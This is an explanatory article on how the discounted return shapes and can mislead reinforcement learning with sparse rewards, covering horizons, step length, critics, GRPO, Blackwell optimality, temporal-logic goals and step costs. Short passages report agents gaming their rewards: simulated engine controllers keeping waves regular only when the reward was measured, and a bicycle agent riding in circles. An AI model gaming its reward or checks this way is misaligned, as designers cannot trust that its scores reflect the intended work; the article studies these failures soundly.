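# Discounted episode return as a feedback signal in sparse-reward reinforcement learning: what it measures and how it can mislead

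## Rewards, returns and discounting when reward is rare

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. Researchers have used the method to build game players and robot controllers, and more recently to train language models on mathematics and programming. In many such tasks the reward is zero at nearly every step, because designers can check only whether the attempt succeeded in the end. They then often summarize the whole attempt with a single number, the discounted return, in which a success counts for less the later it comes.

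### A maze in which only the exit pays

In a maze of square cells with one exit, the agent is the program that moves through the maze, and the environment is everything else. The state is the situation at a given moment, which here is the agent's cell. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell, and each action takes one step. After every step the environment returns a number called the reward, which is 1 for the move that reaches the exit and 0 for any other move. An episode is one run from the starting cell until the agent reaches the exit or a time limit stops it. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training a policy means changing those probabilities.

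A reward like this one, which is zero on almost every step, is called sparse. A dense reward would give information on most steps, for instance by adding a small amount for each cell the agent moves closer to the exit.

An exercise in the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reproduced on the web page *Exercise Solutions*, describes a robot in a maze that gets +1 for escaping and zero at all other times. The total return is the sum of an episode's rewards. In the maze it is 1 for an escape and 0 for a failure, so its average over many episodes is the success probability. But if there is no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will almost surely find the exit eventually and get the same total return as an agent that knows the way. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar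 navigation task in which the plain sum gives the agent no incentive to reach the goal quickly.

Discounting supplies one. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. For an episode of T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T.

In the maze, every term but the last is zero, so an escape on step T scores γ^(T−1) and a failure scores 0. With γ = 0.99, an escape in 20 steps scores 0.83 and an escape in 200 steps scores 0.14. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) write the return of an episode with a single final reward this way in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, and we use the same convention from here on. Some authors start the count one step earlier and get γ^T, which multiplies every return by the same factor and doesn't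 change the ranking of policies. At a later step t, the exit is closer, so its reward is weighted by γ^(T−t).

Discounting can be useful even when speed is not the point. Some tasks never end, and a plain sum of rewards can then grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, notes that with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the return stays finite and the classical methods for computing it gain strong convergence guarantees. The maze hardly needs the first benefit, since its total return can never exceed 1. In practice, discounting is more often used to reduce noise. Two runs from the same cell can end very differently, and Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe discounting as a common way to reduce that variance by softly limiting how far ahead the algorithm looks, though they add that this biases the objective.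 Zhao reports that a lower γ generally makes training with neural networks more stable even when the task itself contains no discounting, and concludes that this blurs what the discount factor is. It may express how much the designer minds delay, or it may have been lowered to make training stable.

### How quickly a reward loses its weight

Two rules of thumb convert γ into a number of steps. The effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ), which is also the discounted return when a reward of 1 arrives on every step forever. The half-life is the delay after which a reward keeps half its weight. Solving γ^n = 1/2 gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(γ). *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses the term for past outcomes that fade from a running total, but the arithmetic is the same for future rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calculates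 how many steps hold all but a share ε of the total discount weight, which for ε = 0.5 is the half-life, rounded up.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Return for an exit on step 10 | On step 100 | On step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.39 | 0.00003 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

A reward's weight falls gradually with delay, with no cutoff at the effective horizon. A reward right at the horizon still has about 37% of its undiscounted weight. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes the agent as neglecting rewards *far* beyond the horizon. At ten times the horizon, the weight is about 0.004%, so a success that late gives a training algorithm almost the same signal as a failure.

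The same paper relates discounting to hazard, a risk that the agent faces on every step. Suppose that after each step short of the maze's exit, a trapdoor opens with probability 1−γ and ends the run. A run that needs T steps to reach the exit survives the first T−1 with probability γ^(T−1), which equals its discounted return in the ordinary maze. So the policy with the highest discounted return in the ordinary maze also has the highest success probability in the maze with trapdoors. At γ = 0.99, a trapdoor opens about once every hundred steps, which may or may not resemble a risk the designer cares about.

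### Steps are not seconds

γ discounts reward once per step, so the rate of discounting in real time depends on how long a step lasts. This is easy to overlook because step length often looks like an engineering detail.

Say the maze robot has a choice of two routes. The short one takes 30 seconds and works half the time; the long one takes 60 seconds and works 90% of the time. Let γ be 0.99. If the robot makes one decision per second, the short route has an expected discounted return of 0.5 × 0.99^29, or 0.37, and the long route has 0.9 × 0.99^59, or 0.50. The long route wins. Now let the robot make ten decisions per second and change nothing else. The routes take 300 and 600 steps, the expected returns fall to about 0.025 and 0.002, and the short, unreliable route wins by a factor of eleven. To keep the original preference the designer would have to raise γ to 0.99^0.1, about 0.999. (How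 γ trades success against speed in general is a matter for the theory.)

Some practitioners state the horizon in seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 and took a step every 0.133 seconds of game time. Its developers defined the horizon as the step length divided by 1−γ, and a γ of 0.9993 came to about 180 seconds. Even with γ this close to 1, at the start of a 45-minute game a reward for winning would have less than a millionth of its full weight. The developers also rewarded progress during play, so OpenAI Five did not have to learn from the final result alone.

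In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they trained controllers for a simulated rocket engine. They varied the time between decisions, Δt, from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time, so a fixed γ would have given horizons that differed by a factor of 32. They instead chose a physical horizon T_h of 10 units and set γ = 1 − Δt/T_h, which gives 0.975 at the shortest interval and 0.2 at the longest. Training went better than with a fixed γ. Preferences still vary somewhat with the interval, because a reward eight time units later keeps 44% of its weight at the shortest interval and 20% at the longest.

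Sometimes the agent controls the length of a step. Williams and colleagues trained a guidance policy for a simulated space-shuttle re-entry in which each action is a stretch of trajectory whose duration the policy chooses. They show that with one positive reward at the end and γ below 1, training favours fewer and longer actions, because T counts decisions. The same flight scores higher in five actions than in fifty, although the shuttle lands no sooner. This preference is hard to guess from the statement "reward 1 for a good landing", but it was welcome in their case because longer actions carried the agent further through the state space and so helped it explore.

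### How a return changes a policy

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy and then raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. The update follows the average of ∇log π(a|s) · G, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, G is the return from that step on, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the network's weights that makes the action more likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, a failed run through the maze has G = 0 and adds nothing to the update. A successful run reinforces every move in it, including detours.

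The credit assignment problem is working out which actions contributed to the outcome. Jaeger and Geiger illustrate it with a chess program that plays a perfect opening, blunders in the middle game and loses. The update then makes all the good opening moves less likely, along with the blunder. In a longer episode, more actions have to be judged from one final number, which Holme and colleagues give as a reason why a longer horizon makes learning harder.

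A critic is a second learned function, which predicts the return still to come from a given state. The direct way to train it is to wait for the episode to end and fit the prediction to the return that followed. Bootstrapping avoids the wait by fitting the prediction for one state to the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next state. In the maze, the cell beside the exit gets a value of 1, the cell behind it gets γ, and the next gets γ², so values spread backwards from the exit one cell at a time. Bootstrapping is fragile when reward is sparse. Jaeger and Geiger point out that when nearly all rewards are zero, a network that predicts the same constant everywhere already has a low error and can get stuck there.

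*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines the advantage of an action as the expected return after taking it in a given state, minus the expected return from that state under the current policy. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With discounting, an escape can therefore make the moves that led to it less likely. If the critic predicts a return of 0.5 and the agent escapes so late that the discounted return is 0.4, the estimated advantage is −0.1.

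Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to train language models on mathematics. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the advantage of each attempt is its score minus the group's mean score, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Every step of an attempt (for a language model, every word or word fragment) gets that same advantage. If two of eight attempts at the maze succeed and the score is total return, the successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight succeed, their total returns are equal and the group provides no learning signal. Their discounted returns would still differ, but only because the attempts differ in length.

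### What designers use the return for

Given these difficulties, a dense reward is often the better choice where a good one exists, but writing one is hard. Holme and colleagues tried sparse success signals for their engine and found them too uninformative for training, but policies exploited their simpler dense rewards. Some policies kept the waves regular only at the moments when the reward was calculated, and others scored well with flat, high-pressure states that contained no detonation waves. The researchers had to revise the reward repeatedly, inspecting the engine's behaviour each time, before it tracked what they wanted. They could at least take measurements from the engine during an episode. For a mathematical proof or a long computer task, a designer may have no trustworthy measure of partial progress and so have to rely on the result of the whole episode.

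Designers use the discounted return in three ways. The first is to train a policy, as above. The second is to train another learned component, most simply a critic fitted to observed returns, but also a reward model, an update rule, or a generator that builds practice environments for an agent. The third is to score a finished system by averaging its return over test episodes and comparing that average with a rival's. Training and scoring can use different measures. OpenAI Five learned from discounted rewards, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that its developers tracked its progress with TrueSkill, a rating based on matches against a fixed pool of opponents.

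The designer's objective is separate from any of these numbers. It may be success probability, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the time allowed, regardless of how quickly. It may be speed, as for a warehouse robot that nearly always arrives. In an arcade game it may be the total score, where a point in the last minute is worth as much as one in the first. Discounted return with a γ below 1 is not identical to any of these objectives, but it can still rank policies in the same order, in which case the mismatch does no harm. For each use, the designer needs to know when the rankings agree and how much is lost when they don't.

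## What theory proves when only success is rewarded

If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the expected discounted return has a simple exact formula. We can use it to calculate how much success probability is lost for speed under the policy with the highest return at a given γ, and how close to 1 γ must be to prevent that loss. The answers depend on the environment, and sometimes on properties of it that are unknown before training.

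### A success probability with random cancellation

Write 1{success} for a quantity that is 1 when an episode succeeds and 0 when it fails. As in the maze, an episode of T steps then has a discounted return of γ^(T−1) · 1{success}. T varies from episode to episode, so the expected discounted return of a policy is the average

J(γ) = E[γ^(T−1) · 1{success}].

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, base their theory on this identity, which factors as J(γ) = p · E[γ^(T−1) | success]. Here p is the success probability, and the expectation is the average discount over successful episodes only. When γ = 1, that average is 1, so J(1) = p.

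The formula does not include the length of failed episodes. Two policies that differ only in when they end failed episodes get the same score, even if one stops after ten steps and the other continues until the time limit, using much more computing time.

The trapdoor interpretation of the maze also applies to episodes of random length. If every step after the first has a probability 1−γ of the episode being cancelled, regardless of what the agent does, then J(γ) is the probability that the agent succeeds before cancellation. Equivalently, the agent has a random deadline that averages 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the effective horizon.

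### Exchanging reliability for speed

Suppose policy A succeeds 95% of the time and takes 150 steps, while policy B succeeds 60% of the time and takes 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, A has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.99^149, or 0.21, and B has 0.6 × 0.99^49, or 0.37. If discounting is treated as a 1% chance of cancellation after each step, then over 1,000 episodes about 210 of A's 950 successes would come before cancellation, compared with about 370 of B's 600. Choosing B for its higher return lowers the probability of success by 35 percentage points.

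With γ = 0.999 the returns are 0.82 for A and 0.57 for B, so the order is now right. To find where it flips, set the two returns equal. This gives γ^100 = 0.6/0.95, and so γ ≈ 0.9954. In general, a slower policy A beats a faster policy B when

γ^(T_A − T_B) > p_B / p_A.

The order of A and B depends only on the difference in their lengths and the ratio of their success probabilities. On a much harder task, where A succeeds 9.5% of the time and B 6%, the order flips at the same γ, although choosing B over A now lowers the success rate by only 3.5 percentage points.

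Each extra step reduces the return by the same fraction, 1% at γ = 0.99, and the reductions compound. The last column below gives the success probability at which a 50-step policy would match A's return.

| γ | Return of A (95%, 150 steps) | Return of B (60%, 50 steps) | Success a 50-step policy needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 0.995 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 58% |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 86% |
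| 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 94% |

### Irregular episode lengths score higher

Expected return also depends on how much episode length varies, which A and B don't show because each has a fixed length. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always succeeds in exactly 10 steps has a return of 0.9^9, or 0.39. A policy that always succeeds in either 1 step or 19, with equal probability, has the same mean length but an expected return of (1 + 0.9^18)/2, or 0.58. A fixed-length policy would have to finish in about 6 steps to match that.

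This happens because γ^(T−1) is convex in T. It falls more slowly as T grows, so saving nine steps in a lucky episode raises the return more than taking nine extra steps in an unlucky one lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so at equal mean length, variation in the length of successes can only raise the average return.

The flat tail also means that the slow outcome can get much worse with little effect on the return. If the unlucky episodes take 29 steps instead of 19, the mean length rises to 15, but the return is still 0.53. If they never reach the goal, the return is 0.5, still higher than that of the policy that always arrives in 10 steps. So the same curve that favours irregular lengths can also favour a policy that sometimes fails over one that always succeeds.

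This matters more when the spread in episode lengths is large relative to the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the 10-step policy scores 0.914 and the irregular one 0.917. A designer who wants the lowest mean time can ignore a gap this small. But for someone who needs predictable arrival times, discounting favors the wrong policy.

### Success first, then the shortest path

Ayoub and colleagues wanted to shorten the reasoning that language models write before an answer without making the answers less accurate, and they went on to try this in experiments. They treat each word fragment as a step, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct, but their proofs apply equally to a maze.

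They start with three policies. Two of them always succeed and need 3 or 4 steps. Policy 1 needs the fourth step with probability q₁, and policy 2 needs it with a larger probability q₂. Policy 3 always stops after 2 steps and succeeds with probability p. The expected returns are

- policies 1 and 2: (1−qᵢ)γ² + qᵢγ³
- policy 3: pγ

Policy 1 beats policy 2 at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Discounting is useful here because success probability alone cannot distinguish the two. Whether policy 1 also beats the hasty policy 3 depends on γ. With q₁ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, policy 1 wins when γ exceeds about 0.915. If the hasty policy succeeds 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.992. The closer the hasty policy's success rate is to policy 1's, the closer γ must be to 1 for policy 1 to win.

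To treat the general case, they expand the return around γ = 1. Let L be the mean length of successful episodes and H the time limit in steps. Then

J(γ) = p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) + R,

where the error R is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)² in size. As γ approaches 1, the term that survives is p. Length enters only through a correction proportional to 1−γ, so for γ close enough to 1 it decides only between policies with equal success. The variation in length that convexity rewards is smaller still and sits in R.

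Policy A shows roughly how close to 1 γ has to be. With γ = 0.999, the formula without R gives A a return of 0.81, and the true value is 0.82. With γ = 0.99, it gives −0.47, which is impossible because the return is never negative. The approximation works when (1−γ)L is well below 1, meaning that typical successes are much shorter than the effective horizon.

The main theorem uses Blackwell optimality, a concept David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ between some threshold and 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest possible success probability and, among policies with that probability, the shortest mean length of successes. The proof follows from the expansion. A rival with a higher p would have a higher return once γ was close enough to 1, because its advantage in p would outweigh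 any difference in length. If the rival instead had the same p and a smaller L, the p terms would cancel and its shorter length would give it the higher return for γ close to 1.

The theorem requires a finite time limit H, finitely many states and actions, and a reward of 1 or 0 that arrives only when the episode ends, with no per-step or other penalties. It concerns the best policy in the set available to the designer, which may be limited to those a particular network can represent. To prove that a Blackwell optimal policy exists, Ayoub and colleagues also assume that this set is finite. The difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ of degree at most H−1, so unless it is zero everywhere, it crosses zero only finitely often. A finite set of policies therefore has finitely many crossings, and once γ passes the last one below 1, the ranking of the policies no longer changes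 as γ approaches 1.

The Blackwell discount factor is the value of γ above which the set of best policies stays the same. If A and B are the only candidates, it is 0.9954.

A Blackwell optimal policy may not exist when policies form a continuous range. Suppose a network has one adjustable weight x between 0 and 1. Its success probability is 1−x², and its successes take 5 steps with probability x and 10 steps otherwise. The expected return is (1−x²)(xγ⁴ + (1−x)γ⁹). Starting from x = 0, a small increase in x always raises the return, because the gain from faster successes is proportional to x and the loss from fewer successes is proportional to x². The best x is therefore above zero for every γ below 1, but it shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is Blackwell optimal. At γ = 0.99 the best x is about 0.026, which lowers the success probability by only 0.07 percentage points.

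Neural networks normally have continuous weights, but Ayoub and colleagues obtain a finite set of policies by considering deployment, where the model always takes its most probable action. With finitely many states and a time limit, only finitely many such policies exist, so the theorem applies to them. This doesn't imply that training, which adjusts the continuous probabilities, will end at the best of these policies.

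### Ranking the rest of the field

The Blackwell discount factor concerns only which policies are optimal. Training and scoring also compare suboptimal policies with each other, and those comparisons may require a higher γ. If we add policy C, which succeeds 50% of the time in 400 steps, and policy D, which succeeds 49% of the time in 20, A is still the best of the four for every γ above 0.9954. But D outscores C until γ^380 exceeds 0.98, at γ of about 0.99995. That may be acceptable, since D gives up one percentage point of success and is twenty times faster.

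Ayoub and colleagues derive an explicit bound for choosing γ in advance when all probabilities and rewards are multiples of some fraction 1/m, but it has no practical use. With ten states, counting the same position at two different times as two states, and probabilities that are all multiples of a tenth, the bound guarantees the right policy only once 1−γ falls below roughly 10^−553, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. For actual training, they recommend searching for the lowest γ at which accuracy on the training problems still matches that of an undiscounted run.

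For any finite collection of tasks, a single γ below 1 works for all of them if it is above the largest of their individual Blackwell discount factors. One task can therefore require a higher γ for the whole collection than the other tasks need.

### A bound that needs only the time limit

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a guarantee that is much easier to use. They train several agents in a shared environment, each with its own goal, and reward each agent only at the end of the episode. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, every success keeps at least a share γ^H of its value, so

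γ^H · p ≤ J(γ) ≤ p.

The bias, or the gap between success probability and expected discounted return, is therefore at most 1−γ^H. Choosing γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps it at or below ξ. For a limit of H = 500 steps and a tolerated bias of ξ = 0.05, the smallest such γ is about 0.9999. Adalat and colleagues use the γ^T convention, which changes this value by less than a millionth.

A small bias also limits how much success probability a designer can lose by maximizing discounted return. The most reliable policy's return is at most ξ below its success probability. If training finds the policy with the highest discounted return, that policy's return is at least as high as the most reliable policy's, and its success probability is at least as high as its own return. Its success probability is therefore at most ξ below that of the most reliable policy, or five percentage points in the example.

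For small ξ, the condition requires an effective horizon of about H/ξ steps. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires a horizon roughly twenty times the time limit, far more than common settings provide. With γ = 0.99 and a 500-step limit, γ^H is 0.007 and the guarantee is nearly useless. Adalat and colleagues used both γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 in their experiments. One of their games lasts up to 256 steps, and at that length γ = 0.99 allows a bias of up to 0.92. They measured success probability separately from the training reward, so a biased return could affect what the agents learned but not the reported success rates.

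The bound covers the worst case, in which the best policy always succeeds and always uses the last available step. No smaller γ would be enough in that case. In less extreme cases, the bound is higher than necessary. For example, A and B are ranked correctly at γ = 0.9954.

Discounting does not change the ranking of policies if every episode lasts exactly H steps, as when an examiner grades the result at a fixed time. Adalat and colleagues show that the expected return is then γ^H · p, so every policy's success probability p is multiplied by the same factor, which preserves the order for any γ above 0. Discounting can change the ranking only when episodes can end early. For that case, Adalat and colleagues note that setting γ = 1 makes the expected return exactly equal to the success probability, and the time limit keeps it finite. This also removes the preference for speed and any noise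 reduction that discounting provided.

### Every fixed value fails somewhere

If episode length is unlimited, then for any γ below 1, a policy can have a higher expected discounted return than another that is more likely to succeed. Suppose one action has a 2% chance of succeeding on the first step and otherwise fails permanently, while another always leads to success on step 459. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, the first action has an expected return of 0.02 and the second has a return of 0.99^458, or about 0.01, so maximizing return selects the action that fails 98% of the time.

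Raising γ only increases the episode length at which the problem appears. A certain success has a lower expected discounted return than a one-step gamble with success probability q if it takes more than 1 + ln(q)/ln(γ) steps. For q = 0.02, that threshold is about 390 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 39,000 at γ = 0.9999.

The right value of γ can depend on probabilities that are hard to estimate even after some experience of the environment. For example, a robot might choose between repeatedly trying a stiff door, which opens on each attempt with probability s, and taking a gamble that immediately succeeds half the time. The door always opens eventually if the robot keeps trying. The expected return from doing so is s/(1−γ(1−s)), which exceeds the gamble's 0.5 only if γ is above 1 − s/(1−s). For s = 0.001 this means γ above about 0.999, and for s = 0.000001, above about 0.999999. After a thousand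 failed attempts, the robot has little basis for telling whether the chance of opening the door is one in ten thousand or one in a million, or whether the door is locked.

### Goals without a deadline

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this difficulty does not come from discounting alone. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for goals that extend over time. Its formulas combine facts about the current state with operators such as "eventually" and "always", so a designer can write "eventually reach the exit" or "always stay out of the pit" without defining a reward. The agent's objective is then to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula, with no discount.

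An algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if for any chosen ε and δ it finds a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1−δ. It must do this in every environment, and the number of steps it observes may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. "On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that such an algorithm exists for a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) only if a fixed finite number of steps is always enough to tell whether the formula is satisfied. This is true of "reach the exit within 500 steps" but not of "eventually reach the exit", because an agent that hasn't arrived yet might still do so.

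The argument uses two rooms, each with two buttons. In the first room, each press of one button opens the exit with probability s, each press of the other opens a pit with probability s, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second room, the buttons are swapped. An agent that keeps pressing the exit button escapes with certainty, but the rooms give identical observations until something opens, and any policy that is nearly optimal in one is far from optimal in the other. The chance that anything opens in N presses is at most 1−(1−s)^N, so an algorithm needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1−s) presses to be right with probability 1−δ in both rooms. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 presses when s is 0.001, and 1.6 million when s is one in a million. The number of states and actions is the same in both cases, so no formula based only on those numbers can give a sufficient number of presses for every s.

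Discounted return does allow PAC guarantees, as earlier work had shown, and the same room helps explain how. Suppose s is 0.0001 and γ is 0.99. Pressing the right button forever has an expected discounted return of 0.0099, and pressing the wrong one has a return of 0. A guarantee of coming within 0.01 of the best return therefore allows an algorithm to choose either button, even though pressing the right one forever always leads to escape eventually and pressing the wrong one never does. Discounting makes the problem learnable because success that takes this long adds very little to the return.

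Yang and colleagues tested this effect by running several published algorithms for temporal-logic goals. In the environment with two actions, they varied s from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the amount of experience needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as s fell. Given enough experience, the algorithms succeeded at each value. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee made in advance for all environments but not success in a particular one.

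Some of those algorithms use discount-like settings with a critical value, beyond which the best policy for the relaxed goal is also best for the original formula. Yang and colleagues observe that this value depends on the environment's transition probabilities, as γ does for the stiff door. Knowing a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition would restore a guarantee, as would including a deadline in the goal. They also mention an earlier proposal, geometric LTL, which attaches a random deadline to each "eventually" or "always". This deadline is much the same as the one in the cancellation reading of γ, but it is an explicit part of the goal.

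### Discounting visits instead of steps

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, accept that result and change how the discount works. They consider tasks that never finish, such as patrolling between two rooms forever. An automaton tracks progress through the temporal logic formula for the task, and the agent satisfies the formula if the automaton passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The usual approach gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and discounts by γ per step.

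In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, a safe route always leads to a cycle with a rewarded visit every second step. A risky route leads with probability α to a cycle with a rewarded visit on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Up to a common factor, the discounted returns are 1/(1−γ²) for the safe route and α/(1−γ) for the risky one, so the return favours the risky route if α is above 1/(1+γ), even though only the safe route always succeeds. Voloshin and colleagues state that this holds for every γ once α exceeds ½, which is slightly too strong. With α = 0.6, their own formula favours the risky route only for γ above ⅔. Raising γ towards 1 makes the error more likely here, whereas it corrects the error when there is a single final reward. Because the rewards keep coming, in the limit the return measures the average rate of visits, which is higher for a 60% chance of double the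 rate than for the safe route.

Eventual discounting multiplies the discount by γ only when the automaton is in an accepting state, so the tenth visit has the same weight whether it comes on step 10 or step 10,000. In the example, the safe route now has a return of 1/(1−γ) and the risky one α/(1−γ), so the safe route has the higher return at every γ. However, the agent has no reason to patrol quickly.

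For a finite set of policies, Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest eventually discounted return has a satisfaction probability within 2m · ln(1/γ) of the best. Here m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs where it ultimately fails. If m is 100, the bound is about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999, but about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

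For a task with one goal, such as the maze, the bound becomes exact if the agent remains in the accepting state once it reaches the exit. A failed run never visits that state, so m is 0 and the return is proportional to success probability for any γ. Eventual discounting then ranks policies just as an undiscounted final reward does. An agent that wanders before reaching the exit still gets the full return, so a designer who also wants speed must specify that separately.

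If the set of policies is infinite, m can be infinite too, because some policies may repeat the task any number of times before failing. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the general problem still has no PAC guarantees. Their objective also doesn't make success less rare, so they pair it with a method that reuses each recorded run as if the agent had begun it at a different stage of the task. The method sped up learning in all their test environments except a driving simulator. They could only judge by eye whether the final policies met their goals, because measuring the probability of satisfying such a formula is an open problem outside small, finite environments.

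## What theory proves when there are also costs, progress rewards or time limits

When success is the only thing rewarded, discounting can favor speed too much. Designers often add other reward terms, such as a penalty for failure, a cost for every step or a bonus for progress. Discounting can then make an agent stall, fail on purpose or circle forever, and raising γ doesn't always help.

### Penalties that shrink with delay

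Suppose a failed episode gives a reward of −1 on its last step. At γ = 0.99, a failure on step 50 has a return of −0.99^49, or about −0.61, and a failure on step 500 has a return of about −0.007. An agent that is certain to fail therefore increases its return by about 0.60 if it delays the failure from step 50 to step 500.

Stalling only wastes time if the position is lost, but it does more harm when the agent still has a chance. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, a loss gives −1, and γ is 0.99. The agent can take a gamble at step 50 that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses, or it can hold out until step 500 and then lose for certain. The gamble has an expected return of (0.4 − 0.6) × 0.61, or about −0.12, while holding out has a return of about −0.007, so the agent holds out and never wins. The gamble has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.9964. Without the penalty for losing,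 the gamble would be worth 0.24 and holding out 0, and the gamble would rank higher at any γ.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the agent can stall indefinitely. For every γ below 1, stalling forever is better than any gamble with less than even odds, because stalling returns 0 and the gamble's expected return is negative. With γ = 1 and a penalty for every failure, including running out of time, the expected return is p − (1−p) = 2p − 1, which ranks policies by their success probability p. If a stalled episode instead ends at the time limit with a reward of 0, stalling beats a gamble with a 40% chance of success even without discounting.

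### Paying for every step

Another common design charges the agent 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. An episode that gets there on step T has a return of −(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which equals −(1−γ^T)/(1−γ). An episode that never gets there has −1/(1−γ). The expected return is then

−1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ) · J(γ),

where J(γ) is the expected return with a single reward of 1 for success. Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change an order, so step costs rank policies exactly as the success reward does. Policy A from the previous section (95% success in 150 steps) scores about −79 at γ = 0.99 and policy B (60% in 50 steps) about −64, so B still wins. A step cost looks like extra pressure to be quick, but here it adds nothing to the pressure that discounting already exerts.

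This equivalence requires a failing agent to keep receiving the step penalty forever. If failure ends the episode, the penalties stop, and failing early can give a higher return than succeeding. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that falls into a pit after 2 steps receives a total discounted penalty of 1.99, while one that walks 50 steps to the exit receives 39.5. Raising γ to 1 widens the gap to 2 against 50. One fix is to add a penalty of γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, to the step that ends in failure. Every failure then has a total discounted penalty of 100, the same as never finishing.

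A time limit also changes how much a failure counts. With γ = 1 and failed episodes that run until the limit, the expected cost is the mean episode length, including failures. Under a 500-step limit, the mean is 167.5 steps for A and 230 for B, so A is better. Under a 200-step limit, it is 152.5 for A and 110 for B, so B is better. The ranking reverses at a limit of about 321 steps. Shortening episodes to save computing time may therefore change which policy is best, even without discounting.

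### A reachable goal that the agent avoids

When every step costs the same, reaching the goal is always better than wandering forever, because it ends the costs. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) shows that unequal costs can reverse this, using a row of positions numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0, the goal is 5, and each action moves one position left or right. Leaving position x costs x + 1, so the walk to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing left at position 0 leaves the agent there and costs 1 per step.

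Without discounting, the total cost is 15 for the walk and infinite for idling. With a discount factor γ, idling forever costs 1/(1−γ) and the walk costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. At γ = 0.9, idling costs 10 and the walk 11.43, so the best discounted policy stays at 0 and never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.95, idling costs 20 and the walk 13.11, so the best policy walks to the goal. The best policy changes at γ ≈ 0.916. Discounting favours idling because the high-cost steps of the walk come early, whereas most of the cost of idling comes late and so has little weight.

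Georgiev and colleagues also prove a general version. Wherever one policy reaches the goal and another can run in a cycle, some choice of positive costs and discount factor makes the best discounted policy miss the goal. This shows that the failure is possible in nearly every environment, but not that it is common at the costs and discounts designers choose. They concede that a careful choice of discount can avoid it, but they prefer to drop the discount, express costs in physical quantities such as time or energy, and let the agent stop at the goal at no further cost.

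### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A designer can help the agent before its first success by rewarding it for getting closer to the goal. This is called reward shaping, and it has gone wrong in the past. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that learned to ride a bicycle with a reward for progress towards a target and ended up riding in circles. It was rewarded during the part of each lap that led towards the target and was not penalised during the part that led away.

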